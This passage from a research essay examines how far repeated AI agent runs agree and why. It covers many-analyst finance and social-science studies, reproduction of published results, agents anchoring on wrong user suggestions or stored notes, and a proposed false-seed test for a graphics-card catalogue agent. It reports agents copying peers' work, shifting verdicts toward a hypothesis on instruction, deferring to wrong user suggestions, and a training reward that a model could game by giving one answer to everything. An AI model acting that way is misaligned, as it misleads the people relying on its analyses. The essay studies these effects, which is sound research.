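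Xie's seeded runs on the graphics cards all used the same wording of the question. A reworded request might ask for every Nvidia desktop card a person could have bought, and a good definition should produce nearly the same list. To test whether the agents had learned the rule about memory versions, someone could have them apply it to cards from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor. The notes contain no total for AMD, so an agent would have to use the rule. If separate runs split and merged the same AMD cards, that would show they shared a rule, but a person would still have to judge whether the rule was good.

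### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A developer can also use agreement as a training reward. The model answers a question many times, the developer treats the most common answer as correct, and training makes that answer more likely. The method needs no answer key, so it is attractive for questions nobody has solved.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another, and gives the same wrong answer to each question whenever it is wrong. Its average accuracy is 50%, and two runs on the same question agree 52% of the time. If training then makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, it gets the first question right every time and the second wrong every time. Runs on the same question now always agree, but the average accuracy is still 50%.

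If all ten runs on each HotpotQA question gave what is now the majority answer, they would agree completely. Accuracy would rise from 73.6% to 78.0% for Llama and from 81.5% to 83.5% for Claude, but fall slightly for Gemini, from 72.2% to 71.7%.

Actual training could do better or worse than this, because it also changes how a model answers other questions. Practice on questions where the majority is right might improve the majority answers elsewhere. A model could also learn to give the same answer to everything, which would earn the full reward. Once all the runs agree, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so it provides no signal for correcting the remaining mistakes. A developer could catch this by regularly testing the model on questions with known answers and stopping when accuracy no longer rises with agreement.

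## Many agents analysing the same data, before and after seeing model reports

Research questions often have no known correct answer, and many leave the researcher to decide what to measure, just as a catalogue request leaves an agent to decide what counts as a product. Social scientists have studied how these decisions affect results by giving many teams the same question and data.

In a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams tested whether immigration makes people less supportive of social policies such as unemployment benefits. Teams could measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving each year, and could choose which countries and survey years to include. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues report in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) that only 8 of 72 teams concluded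 that the data supported the hypothesis.

Menkveld and colleagues (2024) ran a similar study in finance, in which 164 teams used 720 million trades to test six hypotheses about how a market had changed. The teams' estimates varied by about as much as the standard error of a single team's estimate. A standard error covers only the uncertainty from limited data, so they called the variation between teams a nonstandard error.

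### Up in dollars, down in shares

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the finance design with 150 AI agents. Each was a separate run of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on one of the two models that Xie used in Forage (100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6). The agents had every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. They estimated how six features of the market had changed per year, in three stages:

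1. Each agent worked alone and wrote a report. In trial runs agents had found and copied each other's work, so Gao and Xiao put each one in its own sealed workspace.
2. Two AI reviewers rated each report and wrote criticisms, and the agent revised its work.
3. Every agent read the same five reports, the ones with the highest ratings, and revised its work again.

The spread in the table below is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers, in percentage points per year. The bid–ask gap is the difference between the best prices at which traders offer to sell and to buy. The realised gap is an estimate of how much of that difference dealers keep.

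| Feature | Median change per year, stage 1 | Spread, stage 1 | Spread, stage 2 | Spread, stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.1% | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted bid–ask gap | −6.2% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised bid–ask gap | +4.8% | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | +5.8% | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | +3.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact of trades | −10.3% | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

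The instructions asked whether daily trading volume had changed, without saying whether to count dollars or shares, and this choice explains 95% of the variance between agents. The 90 agents that counted dollars found a rise of about 6.1% a year, and the 60 that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6%. Both groups were right, because the fund's price rose enough to more than offset the fall in the number of shares traded. The spread was only 0.25 points among agents that counted dollars and 0.11 among those that counted shares.

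The usual statistical checks did not reveal this, since all 150 volume estimates were statistically significant, some positive and some negative. The median of +5.8% does not reveal it either, as it is positive only because more agents chose dollars than shares. If 16 of the 90 agents that chose dollars had chosen shares, the median would have been negative.

The instructions defined the quoted bid–ask gap, and all 150 agents found that it had narrowed and estimated nearly the same rate. For price impact, which the instructions did not define, the choice of measure explains 62% of the variance in the agents' estimates.

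Agents could disagree even after choosing the same measure. One test of market efficiency is autocorrelation, which is how well one price movement predicts the next and should be zero in an efficient market. Agents that measured only its size found a median rise of 1.6% a year, while agents that kept its sign found a median fall of 0.6% a year.

For market efficiency and the realised gap, no single choice explained more than 17% of the variance, so most of the disagreement came from several choices together. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) also found that agents still disagree a lot when the definition is fixed. They told agents exactly which quantity to estimate in each of three datasets. An AI auditor rejected a third of the 4,946 runs as invalid, but in the remaining runs on one dataset, about television news and political views, the estimates still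 ranged from negative to positive. The agents had controlled for different variables, combined the survey years differently and used different regression methods.

### Written criticism and top-rated reports

Written review changed many answers but didn't bring them closer together. Between the first two stages, 42% of agents changed a measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a point a year, yet every spread changed by less than 11%. Across the six questions, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it. Each agent had received different criticisms, so the reviews didn't push the estimates in a common direction.

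*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), an earlier paper on the same pilot, reports that feedback reduced the spread between Menkveld's human teams by 47% across four stages. The teams also saw top-rated papers during those stages, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of written review alone. The hypotheses and data were also mostly different.

The five top-rated reports had a much larger effect. Gao and Xiao group estimates into families that use the same basic measure. In the families that converged, the spread fell by 80–99% from the first stage to the third. The pooled spreads in the table fell for price impact and both bid–ask gaps, stayed the same for volume, and rose for efficiency and volatility.

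Estimates of the trend in efficiency became more spread out because the reports led many agents to switch from autocorrelation to the variance ratio, which they then used in different ways. The variance ratio compares price movements over longer and shorter periods. Some agents measured its absolute distance from the efficient value and found almost no trend, while others kept the sign of the difference and found a rise of about 5.5% a year.

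For volatility, the share of agents that accounted separately for the years 2020 and 2022 rose from 1% to 96%. The median estimate fell from a rise of about 3% a year to about 0.2% or 1.2%, depending on whether the agent analysed volatility itself or its logarithm. Although the agents agreed almost completely on the new method, their estimates ended up further apart. They were also estimating something different, because a trend that sets aside two unusual years is not the same as a trend over the whole decade.

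### Was it reasonable to copy?

The unchanged spread for volume hides a large exchange of definitions:

| Measure in stage 1 | Dollars in stage 3 | Shares in stage 3 | Number of trades in stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars (90 agents) | 4 | 78 | 8 |
| Shares (60 agents) | 41 | 10 | 9 |

Of the agents that had counted dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao call this imitation because the agents had no analytical reason to swap measures. If one measure had been better for the question, agents that weighed the arguments should mostly have switched to it.

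Two of the five reports used shares, two used dollars and one used the number of trades. If agents had copied a report at random, about 40% of those that started with dollars would have ended up with dollars. Only 4% did, so random copying can't explain the switches. Most agents seem to have moved away from whatever they had used before. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it asked for "another revised version". The counts compare the first stage with the third, so some agents may also have switched after the written review. A group explicitly allowed to leave its work unchanged would show how much the request for a revision mattered.

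Because of the exchange, the tighter spreads within the two volume families also come mostly from agents that had switched into them. Only 14 agents kept their measure, which is too few to show whether agents that stayed in a family converged.

Copying a highly rated report can still be reasonable. If the ratings reflect quality, an agent that defers to them will usually improve its answer, and it can also check the reports' arguments. Price impact is the best example. Four of the five reports measured the effect of individual trades, and the fifth used the Amihud ratio, which divides the size of a price change by the value of trading. Of the 60 agents that had used the Amihud ratio, 58 switched to measuring the effect of individual trades, and all 84 that already did this continued. The question was about the price impact "of trades", so the switch was at least defensible. Gao and Xiao are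 less sure, because the two measures capture different things and an agent that chose the Amihud ratio wasn't necessarily wrong.

This defence depends on ratings from Sonnet and Opus, the same models that wrote the reports. A reviewer may prefer the measures that its own model tends to choose. Gao and Xiao acknowledge this possibility but didn't test for it. An experimenter could also check whether agents judge the argument or simply imitate by giving some of them a flawed report with a high rating, which only imitating agents should adopt.

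The volume switches are harder to defend. An agent that read strong reports using both measures had reason to report both results or to say that the question was ambiguous. But the results file allowed only one estimate per question, so the agent had to choose one for its main answer.

After the third stage, all 150 agents had read the same five reports, so their agreement on price impact is weak evidence that the measure was right. For the same reason, the three matching totals of 266 in Forage are also weak evidence.

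### Each model has its own habits

Even in the first stage, an agent's choices were largely predictable from its model. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while all the Opus agents used the variance ratio. For volume, half the Sonnet agents and 80% of the Opus agents measured it in dollars.

In a pilot, Gao and Xiao also ran the first stage with 35 agents on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. On well-defined questions, the Codex and Claude agents gave almost the same answers. The median change in the quoted bid–ask gap was −6.17% a year for Codex and −6.21% for Claude. But 34 of the 35 Codex agents measured volume in shares, and their estimates of its trend had a spread of 1.69 points, compared with 10.69 for Claude. A researcher who ran only Codex would think the definition of volume was settled, even though most Opus agents found the opposite trend. The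 Codex agents didn't go through the later stages, so we don't know whether they would have copied the top-rated reports.

In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) found similar habits in 158 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the tasks from the human finance study. Because the trading data were confidential, the model wrote programs from a description of the data, and the researchers' system ran them locally. On market efficiency, every run fitted a trend line, but only 36% of the human teams did. None of the runs removed or limited extreme values, while about a third of the teams did. On five of the six hypotheses, the middle 80% of answers covered a narrower range for the AI runs than for the human teams.

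A narrower range of estimates didn't always mean that the AI runs' answers were close to the human teams'. Huang and colleagues recalculated every analysis from a standard menu of choices to make the results comparable. The median change in market efficiency was then +3.5% a year for the AI runs and −4.8% for the human teams. The medians of the originally submitted estimates were much closer, at −0.2% and −1.1%. Huang and colleagues describe the AI runs as potentially "confidently wrong" by the human standard, but they don't claim that this standard is always right.

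More than half of the human teams averaged percentage changes from one period to the next, a method that can give badly wrong results with daily data. For example, a measure that alternates between 100 and 50 falls by 50% one day and rises by 100% the next, so its average change is +25% a day even though it has no upward trend. None of the AI runs used this method, so in this case their uniformity meant that they all avoided an error many people made.

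Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration task to 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex, on newer AI models, and conclude that agents can match or exceed the variety of human methods. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. This seems to contradict the earlier findings, but much of Claude Code's variety came from single runs that each tried dozens of statistical models. Codex's statistical models were more alike than the human teams' were, with a median similarity of 0.70 (on a 0 to 1 scale) compared with about 0.45. Both agents also used a narrower selection of countries than the human teams did. An agent can therefore try many options in each run and still make some of the same choices every time.

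### Reproducing published results

Agents agree most closely when they all receive the original code. In a separate experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues asked both agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 paper by Brady and Finnigan on the same immigration question. A coefficient counted as an exact match if its odds ratio and z-score were the same to three decimal places and it had the same number of significance stars. Depending on the condition, the agents received anything from the research question alone to all the original materials. The methods section lists ten runs per agent in each condition, although the results section lists five for one of them.

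Claude Code and Codex both matched 100% of the coefficients when they had the original code. Without it, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% on average. Codex's highest average without the code was 39%, when it had both a description of the method and the published results, but some of those runs recovered almost every coefficient and others almost none.

The broad conclusions were much easier to reproduce. With the least information, Claude Code got both the direction and the significance right for 69% of the coefficients and Codex for 78%. Once they had a description of the statistical model, both exceeded 91%.

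The exact numbers depended on choices that the paper didn't mention. One was how to treat 999,996, the survey's code for people who didn't state their income. Others concerned education categories, self-employment and the baseline country. Different reasonable guesses changed the sample for each outcome by up to about 1,000 people.

Identical coefficients therefore establish that the agents followed the same procedure on the same data, which rules out missing files and undocumented steps as reasons to doubt the published numbers. But the procedure could still be wrong. If a script wrongly treated 999,996 as a real income, every agent that ran it would get the same wrong coefficient.

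The published table appears to contain a misprint. One coefficient has two stars, but its z-score of 2.458 qualifies for only one under the table's own key, and the original code produces one. The strict score should therefore be 71 out of 72 rather than the 100% that the paper reports, since an agent that matched all 72 would have copied the error.

Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team that had studied whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. This was more guidance than an open question but less than complete code. The agents could depart from the method where they saw good reason, but their estimates clustered around that team's result. Bertran and colleagues take this as evidence that the choices the team left undocumented made little difference. That is a fair conclusion about that method, but the clustering doesn't show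 whether the method was better than those of the other 28 teams.

### Opposite verdicts from similar estimates

When the agents in Alizadeh's study designed their own immigration analyses, most of their estimates were compatible with no effect. Only 2 of the 20 Claude Code runs and 3 of the 20 Codex runs concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy, which fits the human results. But the runs did share a source of information, because their prompt mentioned an earlier study's finding of no general effect.

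Another set of runs had an extra instruction to "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". The number of Claude Code runs that reported support rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, but their estimates barely changed. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, went from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error. The number of Codex runs that reported support rose from 3 to 5.

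In each condition, 18 of Claude Code's 20 runs reached the same verdict, but the verdicts in the two conditions were opposite. Someone who saw only the level of agreement couldn't have told the conditions apart. Claude Code was following an explicit instruction, so this isn't evidence of a hidden bias, but a reader who sees the verdict without the instruction that produced it could be misled.

Missing decision rules can't be the main reason for the change, although Alizadeh and colleagues say they are. A decision rule states in advance what would count as support, such as four significant negative effects out of six. Of Claude Code's 20 plans under each prompt, 11 contained a rule under the neutral prompt and 8 did when the prompt asked for supportive results. Only 12 runs with the supportive prompt lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 18 supportive verdicts came from runs that had one. Under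 the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule found support. The rules may have offered little protection because the agents rarely returned to them. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan.

A stated belief had less effect than an instruction. When the prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believed the hypothesis, Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 and Codex's from 3 to 4, changes that could easily be due to chance. Bertran and colleagues saw a similar pattern in four other models. Whether the prompt called a hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but the gap between the most sceptical prompt and one that encouraged agents to hunt for support ranged from 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

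*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that beliefs had a stronger effect. Its agents had different personas and often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. On an immigration dataset, they reproduced 72% of the gap between human researchers with different ideologies. A full persona may influence an agent more than one sentence about a belief does. Alizadeh and colleagues could also have missed a small effect with 20 runs per condition.

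### Running all the defensible versions

Gao and Xiao conclude that researchers shouldn't try to make agents agree when a question has several defensible answers. They propose using agents to find those answers and measure how much a conclusion depends on the choice between them. Their method, agentic multiverse analysis, starts from a published paper and its data:

1. One agent reproduces the published estimates.
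2. A second lists the choices a researcher could have made, such as how to define the outcome and whom to include.
3. A third rejects choices that are unjustified, statistically invalid or redundant. It also chooses the test of significance. It does this before anyone has calculated the alternative estimates, so it can't favour the choices that give a convenient result.
4. A fourth runs the combinations of the most important remaining choices, and a fifth checks its code.
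5. Two more agents compare the results with what the paper's authors wrote and produce a report.

The report gives the share of estimates that have the same direction as the published one, and the survival rate, which is the share that are also statistically significant.

Gao and Xiao applied the method to ten papers from a management journal. The agents listed 1,857 options, rejected 281 of them and produced 1,755 estimates, at a cost of $28 to $96 per paper. Survival rates for the main findings ranged from 0% to 78%. In one paper, all 216 estimates had the published direction, but only 30% survived. Among the distinct estimates, 58% survived under that paper's definition of the outcome, compared with 2% under another. Because the agents didn't all copy the paper's definition, a reader can decide which one fits the question.

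For trading volume, the method would show both a rise in dollars and a fall in shares. For the graphics cards, it could give one total for each defensible counting rule, and users could pick the total that suits their purpose.

A high survival rate doesn't prove that a finding is right. In another of the ten papers, 91 of 192 estimates survived, but 90 of those also showed an "effect" before the supposed cause had happened. The estimates also share data and many choices, so they are far from independent. A low rate may only mean that the study had too little data. The ten papers weren't a random sample, so their rates can't show how reliable published research is in general.

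The results also depend on which model lists and screens the choices. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole process with a model from OpenAI, the two models gave the same rating to 66% of the options that could be compared. They agreed on 74% of the options about statistical method but only 60% of those about what to measure and whom to include. Their overall verdicts matched for six of the ten papers. For one of the other four, the second model never proposed a correction for existing trends that the first had applied throughout, and its analysis gave a survival rate of 46% instead of 10%. Because of these differences, Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models.

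*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* proposes sampling analyses rather than listing them. Agents carry out many plausible analyses, and the m-value is the probability that one of these would produce a claim at least as extreme as the published one. This probability also depends on which agents do the sampling. A result based on dollar volume would look unusual in a sample of Gao and Xiao's Codex agents, only 1 in 35 of which used dollar volume, but ordinary among the Opus agents, four in five of which did. A list would include both definitions of volume, as long as each was suggested by at least one model.

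## Tests with wrong or misplaced knowledge

When an agent's notes are correct, it reaches the same answer whether it checks them or just follows them. Xie's agents read unaltered notes, and Gao and Xiao's agents read only top-rated reports, so neither experiment can distinguish calibration from anchoring. A test with a false seed, a wrong answer deliberately placed in the notes, can distinguish them, because a calibrated agent should correct the error and an anchored agent should repeat it.

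An agent is calibrated if correct notes help it and false ones do little harm. An agent that never uses its notes will also resist false ones, so the experimenter needs to compare runs with false notes, correct notes and no notes.

### A wrong answer suggested by the user

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, compared these conditions on questions about invented people and events, which no model could answer from memory. One question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Each question has its own small set of documents. Three are records from the time that name the right author, and three are later records that name a wrong one. The agent can search or open documents up to eight times before it answers.

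Each question came in four versions. In one, the user only asked the question. In two others, the user suggested an answer, wrong in one version and right in the other, and added "but I'm not sure — can you check?" In the last, the agent was prompted to state its own hypothesis before searching. Nine models answered 200 questions in each version. Xiao and Yu left out a tenth, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its answers were missing.

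| Model | Accuracy lost with a wrong suggestion | Opened evidence for the right answer, no suggestion | Opened it, wrong suggestion | Gave the suggested answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77% | 77% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | 77% | 78% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 74% | 75% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 points | 75% | 74% | 18% |
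| GLM-5 | 21 points | 76% | 74% | 25% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 22 points | 75% | 68% | 45% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34 points | 58% | 26% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 points | 76% | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 points | 76% | 21% | 12% |

Six of the nine models became less accurate, even though the user had asked them to check. The two GPT models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence. Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its searches, compared with 14% when there was no suggestion. The search tool matched keywords, so these searches mostly returned documents that supported the wrong candidate. Accuracy might have fallen less with a search engine that ranks pages by meaning. Qwen3-Next usually had the contrary documents in its search results but opened them less often than it did without a suggestion. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened them almost as often as they did without one, but were more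 likely to give the wrong answer anyway.

The right suggestion raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points. Luna anchored strongly on the suggestion. It had both the largest gain and the largest loss, so its accuracy differed by 74 points depending on whether the user was right. The three larger Claude models answered as accurately with a wrong suggestion as without one.

Asking agents for their own hypothesis made little difference. Only GLM-5's accuracy changed clearly, rising by 9.5 points. Agents have no basis for a guess about an invented book, so their hypotheses may not have named anyone. The result therefore doesn't show that agents are less attached to their own ideas than to a user's.

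A suggestion from a user also differs from a stored note, since a model may follow it simply because a user made it. In another test, which is closer to Forage, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of earlier unsuccessful searches and described it as either the agent's own work or a previous assistant's notes. The description had no detectable effect on how readily any model changed direction.

The content of earlier work did matter. Qwen3-Next always found the productive line of search when it had no earlier work. It found it 87% of the time after ten steps of irrelevant searches, and 23.5% of the time after ten steps along a dead end. Seven other models succeeded 4 to 17 percentage points less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant searches, while MiniMax showed no drop. A record of failed work can therefore keep an agent on the wrong path even if the record contains no false answer.

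Telling agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis helped most of the models Xiao and Yu tried it on. Sol regained 40 of the 42 points of accuracy it had lost, and Luna regained 30 of 44. GLM-5 gained 30 points, more than it had lost because of the suggestion, so the instruction probably helped with other mistakes too. But MiniMax became 10.5 points less accurate even though it opened more of the contrary evidence, so the instruction can't help much if an agent misjudges what it finds.

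Telling agents to open a source for each candidate they had seen helped less. Luna gained 16.5 points and Qwen3-Next gained 1.5. An agent that has seen only one candidate can follow this instruction without looking for another.

These results concern accuracy across many questions, with one run per question in each version, so they don't show how closely repeated runs on one question would agree.

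### When agents copy past mistakes

Stored work can mislead an agent even if nobody plants an error in it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that save each finished task and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. One agent wrote code to answer questions about medical records, another planned a car's path, and a third identified attacks on a network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which is far behind current models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

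The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so this pattern alone doesn't prove copying. A comparison of rules for adding to the memory is more informative:

| What the agent stored | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
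| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks approved by a language model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the correct answer closely enough | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The medical and driving agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing. Xiong and colleagues then repeated the driving test but replaced each stored path with the correct one. When the agent saved everything, the gap between the normal and the corrected memory widened over time, because later runs used earlier runs' errors as examples. During Forage's development, a note reflecting knowledge of the grading criteria similarly spread to later runs, and Xie excluded those runs from the results.

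Strict selection worked best, but it used the answer key to stand in for a human reviewer. An open-ended catalogue has no answer key, so the realistic alternative is approval by a language model. This nearly doubled the medical agent's original score but left the driving agent's score below its starting point. The judge's quality also mattered when the system deleted memories that seemed unhelpful. For the network agent, deletion raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% with the answer key as judge, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% with a language model as judge.

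### Letting an agent check where a lesson came from

Newer systems usually store short lessons instead of whole tasks, which adds another source of error. A system may receive only a report of whether a run succeeded or failed, so it has to guess which of the run's many actions mattered. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated household. According to one lesson, a task involving a lamp was finished once the object lay beside the lit lamp. The run that produced the lesson contradicted it, but an agent given only the lesson couldn't check this, and it failed a task it could solve without notes.

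Lee and colleagues built WikiTrace, which links each lesson to a summary and the full record of the run behind it. They prompt the agent to follow the links when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. They compared WikiTrace with the same lessons without links on eight sets of tasks in simulated worlds and software tools. The average score was 79.5 without lessons, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links.

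An average can hide tasks that the agent failed because of the notes, so Lee and colleagues also measured regression, the rate at which an agent failed tasks it usually solved without notes. Regression was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links. But when they reran the agent without notes, it failed 9.7% of those tasks. Runs vary, so some of the failures with notes would have happened anyway, and even the unlinked lessons made the agent more dependable overall.

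Some of the failures came from the notes. A language model examined 355 failures, across all the memory methods, on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without notes. It traced 52% of them to a lesson that the agent followed. Lessons that were wrong or used where they didn't apply caused 26 failures when the agent had only the lessons and 13 when it also had the links.

The links may not fully explain this result, because only the agents with links were told to check doubtful lessons. In the simulated worlds, even runs that never opened a source scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than matching runs with the lessons alone. The instruction alone could have made the agent more selective, although these runs may also differ in other ways because the agent chose when to open a source. Testing a group with a warning about unreliable lessons but no sources would help separate the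 two effects.

Lee and colleagues also report how much scores varied across three trials, with each method building its notes anew in every trial. Notes didn't generally make scores more consistent across trials. Averaged over the eight sets of tasks, the standard deviation was 1.9 points without notes, 3.0 with the lessons alone, 2.8 with the links, and 2.1 with another method, which turns successful runs into reusable workflows much like skill files.

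The contrast was sharpest on a Minecraft crafting test with items that had not appeared in the earlier runs. The lessons raised success from 56.3% to 73.0%, but the standard deviation rose from 1.2 to 10.7 points, probably because some trials produced better lessons than others. The standard deviation is a rough estimate from three trials, and it measures variation in the score for the whole test, not disagreement on a single task. Still, the result suggests that agreement among runs using one set of lessons is weak evidence of what another set would have produced.

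### Memories that have no bearing on the answer

An accurate memory can still be irrelevant to a factual question. Someone may have learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, but that isn't evidence that it is. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed such beliefs and preferences in simulated conversations, then asked factual questions that the memories should not affect.

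DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of these questions correctly without memory, 61.7% with the full conversation, and between 56.3% and 63.4% with seven different memory systems. The share of answers that matched the misleading memory rose from 18.7% without memory to between 32.0% and 42.7% with the memory systems. Only the increase is evidence of anchoring, because the model sometimes made the same mistake without having seen the memory.

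Agents also had trouble when a user's preference had changed. This is relevant to Forage, which keeps a mistaken note alongside its correction. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, and a memory system called Mem0, accuracy was 53% when the system retrieved only the updated preference and 26% when it retrieved both versions. The two groups contained different questions, so part of the gap may reflect difficulty. A better model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, coped better, scoring 73% with another memory system, A-Mem, compared with 24% for Qwen3-8B. A-Mem almost always retrieved both versions for Qwen3-8B.

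General warnings had mixed effects. A reminder to use memory only when appropriate raised DeepSeek's score by 31.6 points on questions where a memory in the full conversation conflicted with evidence. But it lowered scores by 13 to 21 points on questions where the agent should have used the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average scores by 10 to 28 points. Forage's fixed questions are more specific, but they could fail in the same way.

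### Reusing an earlier solution

An agent can copy a total, but it can't expect one problem's solution to work on a different problem. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses this to test whether agents can reuse what they have learned. Each problem is a simulated system, such as two populations that compete for hidden resources. The agent spends a limited budget on experiments and writes a program containing the equations it thinks govern the system. It solves the problem if the program predicts the results of new experiments accurately enough.

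For the transfer test, the researchers built groups of three systems. The first and the related system share a mechanism, which acts on different variables in each. The control system is the same as the related one except that it has a different mechanism. After an agent had investigated the first system, fresh copies of it tackled the other two from three starting points:

| Starting point | Related system solved | Control system solved |
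|---|---|---|
| No program | 4 of 35 | 1 of 35 |
| The agent's own program for the first system | 6 of 35 | 0 of 35 |
| The true program for the first system | 10 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

With their own earlier program, agents produced two more solutions on the related system and one fewer on the control than they did without a program. These differences are far too small to show a benefit or a harm. The 95% intervals for the related system, 5–26% without a program and 8–33% with the agent's own, largely overlap.

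Agents whose own program was correct solved the related system in 5 of 6 cases, while fresh agents solved it in 2 of the same 6. Agents whose program was incorrect solved it in 1 of 29 cases, and fresh agents solved it in 2 of those 29. The incorrect programs clearly didn't help. They may have done harm, but fresh agents solved so few of these cases that harm would be hard to detect.

Ji and colleagues also pooled all the agents that held a correct program, whether their own or one supplied by the researchers. These agents solved the related system in 15 of 42 cases, compared with 5 of 64 for the rest, a difference chance would rarely produce (p = 0.002). On the control system, they solved 2 of 42 and the rest solved 1 of 64. This is reasonable evidence that agents can apply correct knowledge to a new problem, but it comes from only four groups of systems, each used with nine models, and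 in 10 of the 15 successes the researchers had supplied the program.

### An experiment for the graphics cards

A false-seed test of Forage would reuse Xie's request for a complete list of Nvidia desktop cards from 1990 to 2024 and use one model throughout. Each run would start from a frozen copy of its notes and add nothing to them, so no run could influence another. The experimenter would mix runs from all conditions in random order over the same few days, so that a change to a website would affect every condition equally.

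There would be four arms:

- **No notes.** These runs show how much the agent's answers vary when it works out everything for itself.
- **Definitions without totals.** The notes contain written rules for memory versions, connectors and relabelled cards, along with advice about sources.
- **Definitions with a false total.** The rules and advice are the same, but one added note gives a wrong number of products. Half the runs get a number that is too low and half get one that is too high.
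- **Separately built notes.** Six knowledge bases come from six series of runs, each of which started without notes. Three new runs read each one.

Removing the totals takes more than deleting one number. The note from Xie's seeded run 005 has 266 in its name, and an agent could estimate the total from the record counts and the percentage in the note's text. Counts for each series and ready-made product lists would also have to be removed, because an agent can add up the counts or count the products in a list.

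| Arm | If notes calibrate | If notes anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | Totals and lists vary | The same |
| Definitions without totals | Runs treat doubtful cards alike and come close to the correct list | Totals vary about as much as without notes, because there is no number to copy |
| Definitions with a false total | Runs still come close to the correct list, and some point out the discrepancy | Runs approach the false total by leaving out real cards or adding wrong ones |
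| Separately built notes | Lists from all six bases are better than those without notes, and stated rules explain most remaining differences | Runs agree with others that read the same base and with its total, but the bases disagree for no stated reason |

An arm with the correct total would be less useful here, because both explanations predict the same answer. The false totals need to be plausible, since even an easily led agent might reject a total of 50. If the correct list had 280 cards, for instance, the false totals could be 240 and 320. The pull of the false number would then be

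pull = (average with 320 − average with 240) ÷ (320 − 240)

A pull of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means the runs copied it. If the averages were 268 and 292, the pull would be 24 ÷ 80 = 0.3.

Some pull on the denominator can be sensible. An agent that considers its own count and an earlier total equally reliable should settle halfway between them, which gives a pull of 0.5. The list of cards is a stricter test because, if only 280 cards exist, a list of 320 must contain at least 40 duplicates or mistakes, however much the agent trusted its notes.

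### Scoring each card

Two people would separately compile the correct list, using the definition written in the notes, and then resolve their differences. They would label each doubtful card with the rule that decides it, so that anyone who preferred another rule could rescore the runs. Rescoring matters for the separately built notes because their definitions may differ for good reasons.

Scoring individual cards catches errors that cancel out in a total. A run could report 280 cards while missing 20 real ones and including 20 duplicates. Its total would be correct, but its precision and recall would both be 260 ÷ 280, or 93%. The doubtful cards should have a separate score, because almost any competent run will find the famous ones.

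The experimenter should record both the list and the denominator, since notes could affect the Planner and the Evaluator differently. The Planner might find all 280 cards while the Evaluator still used 320 as the total, or the Evaluator might correct the total after the Planner had already stopped at 240.

### How many runs it would take

The number of runs depends on how much the totals vary and how small an effect the experimenter wants to detect. Xie's six cold Sonnet runs had a spread of 91. Six random draws from a normal distribution have an average spread of about 2.5 standard deviations, so the standard deviation σ was probably around 36. For a difference δ between two averages, the usual approximation for the number of runs in each group is

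n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a 40-card difference between the groups with low and high false totals (a pull of 0.5) takes about 13 runs per group, and detecting a 20-card difference takes about 51.

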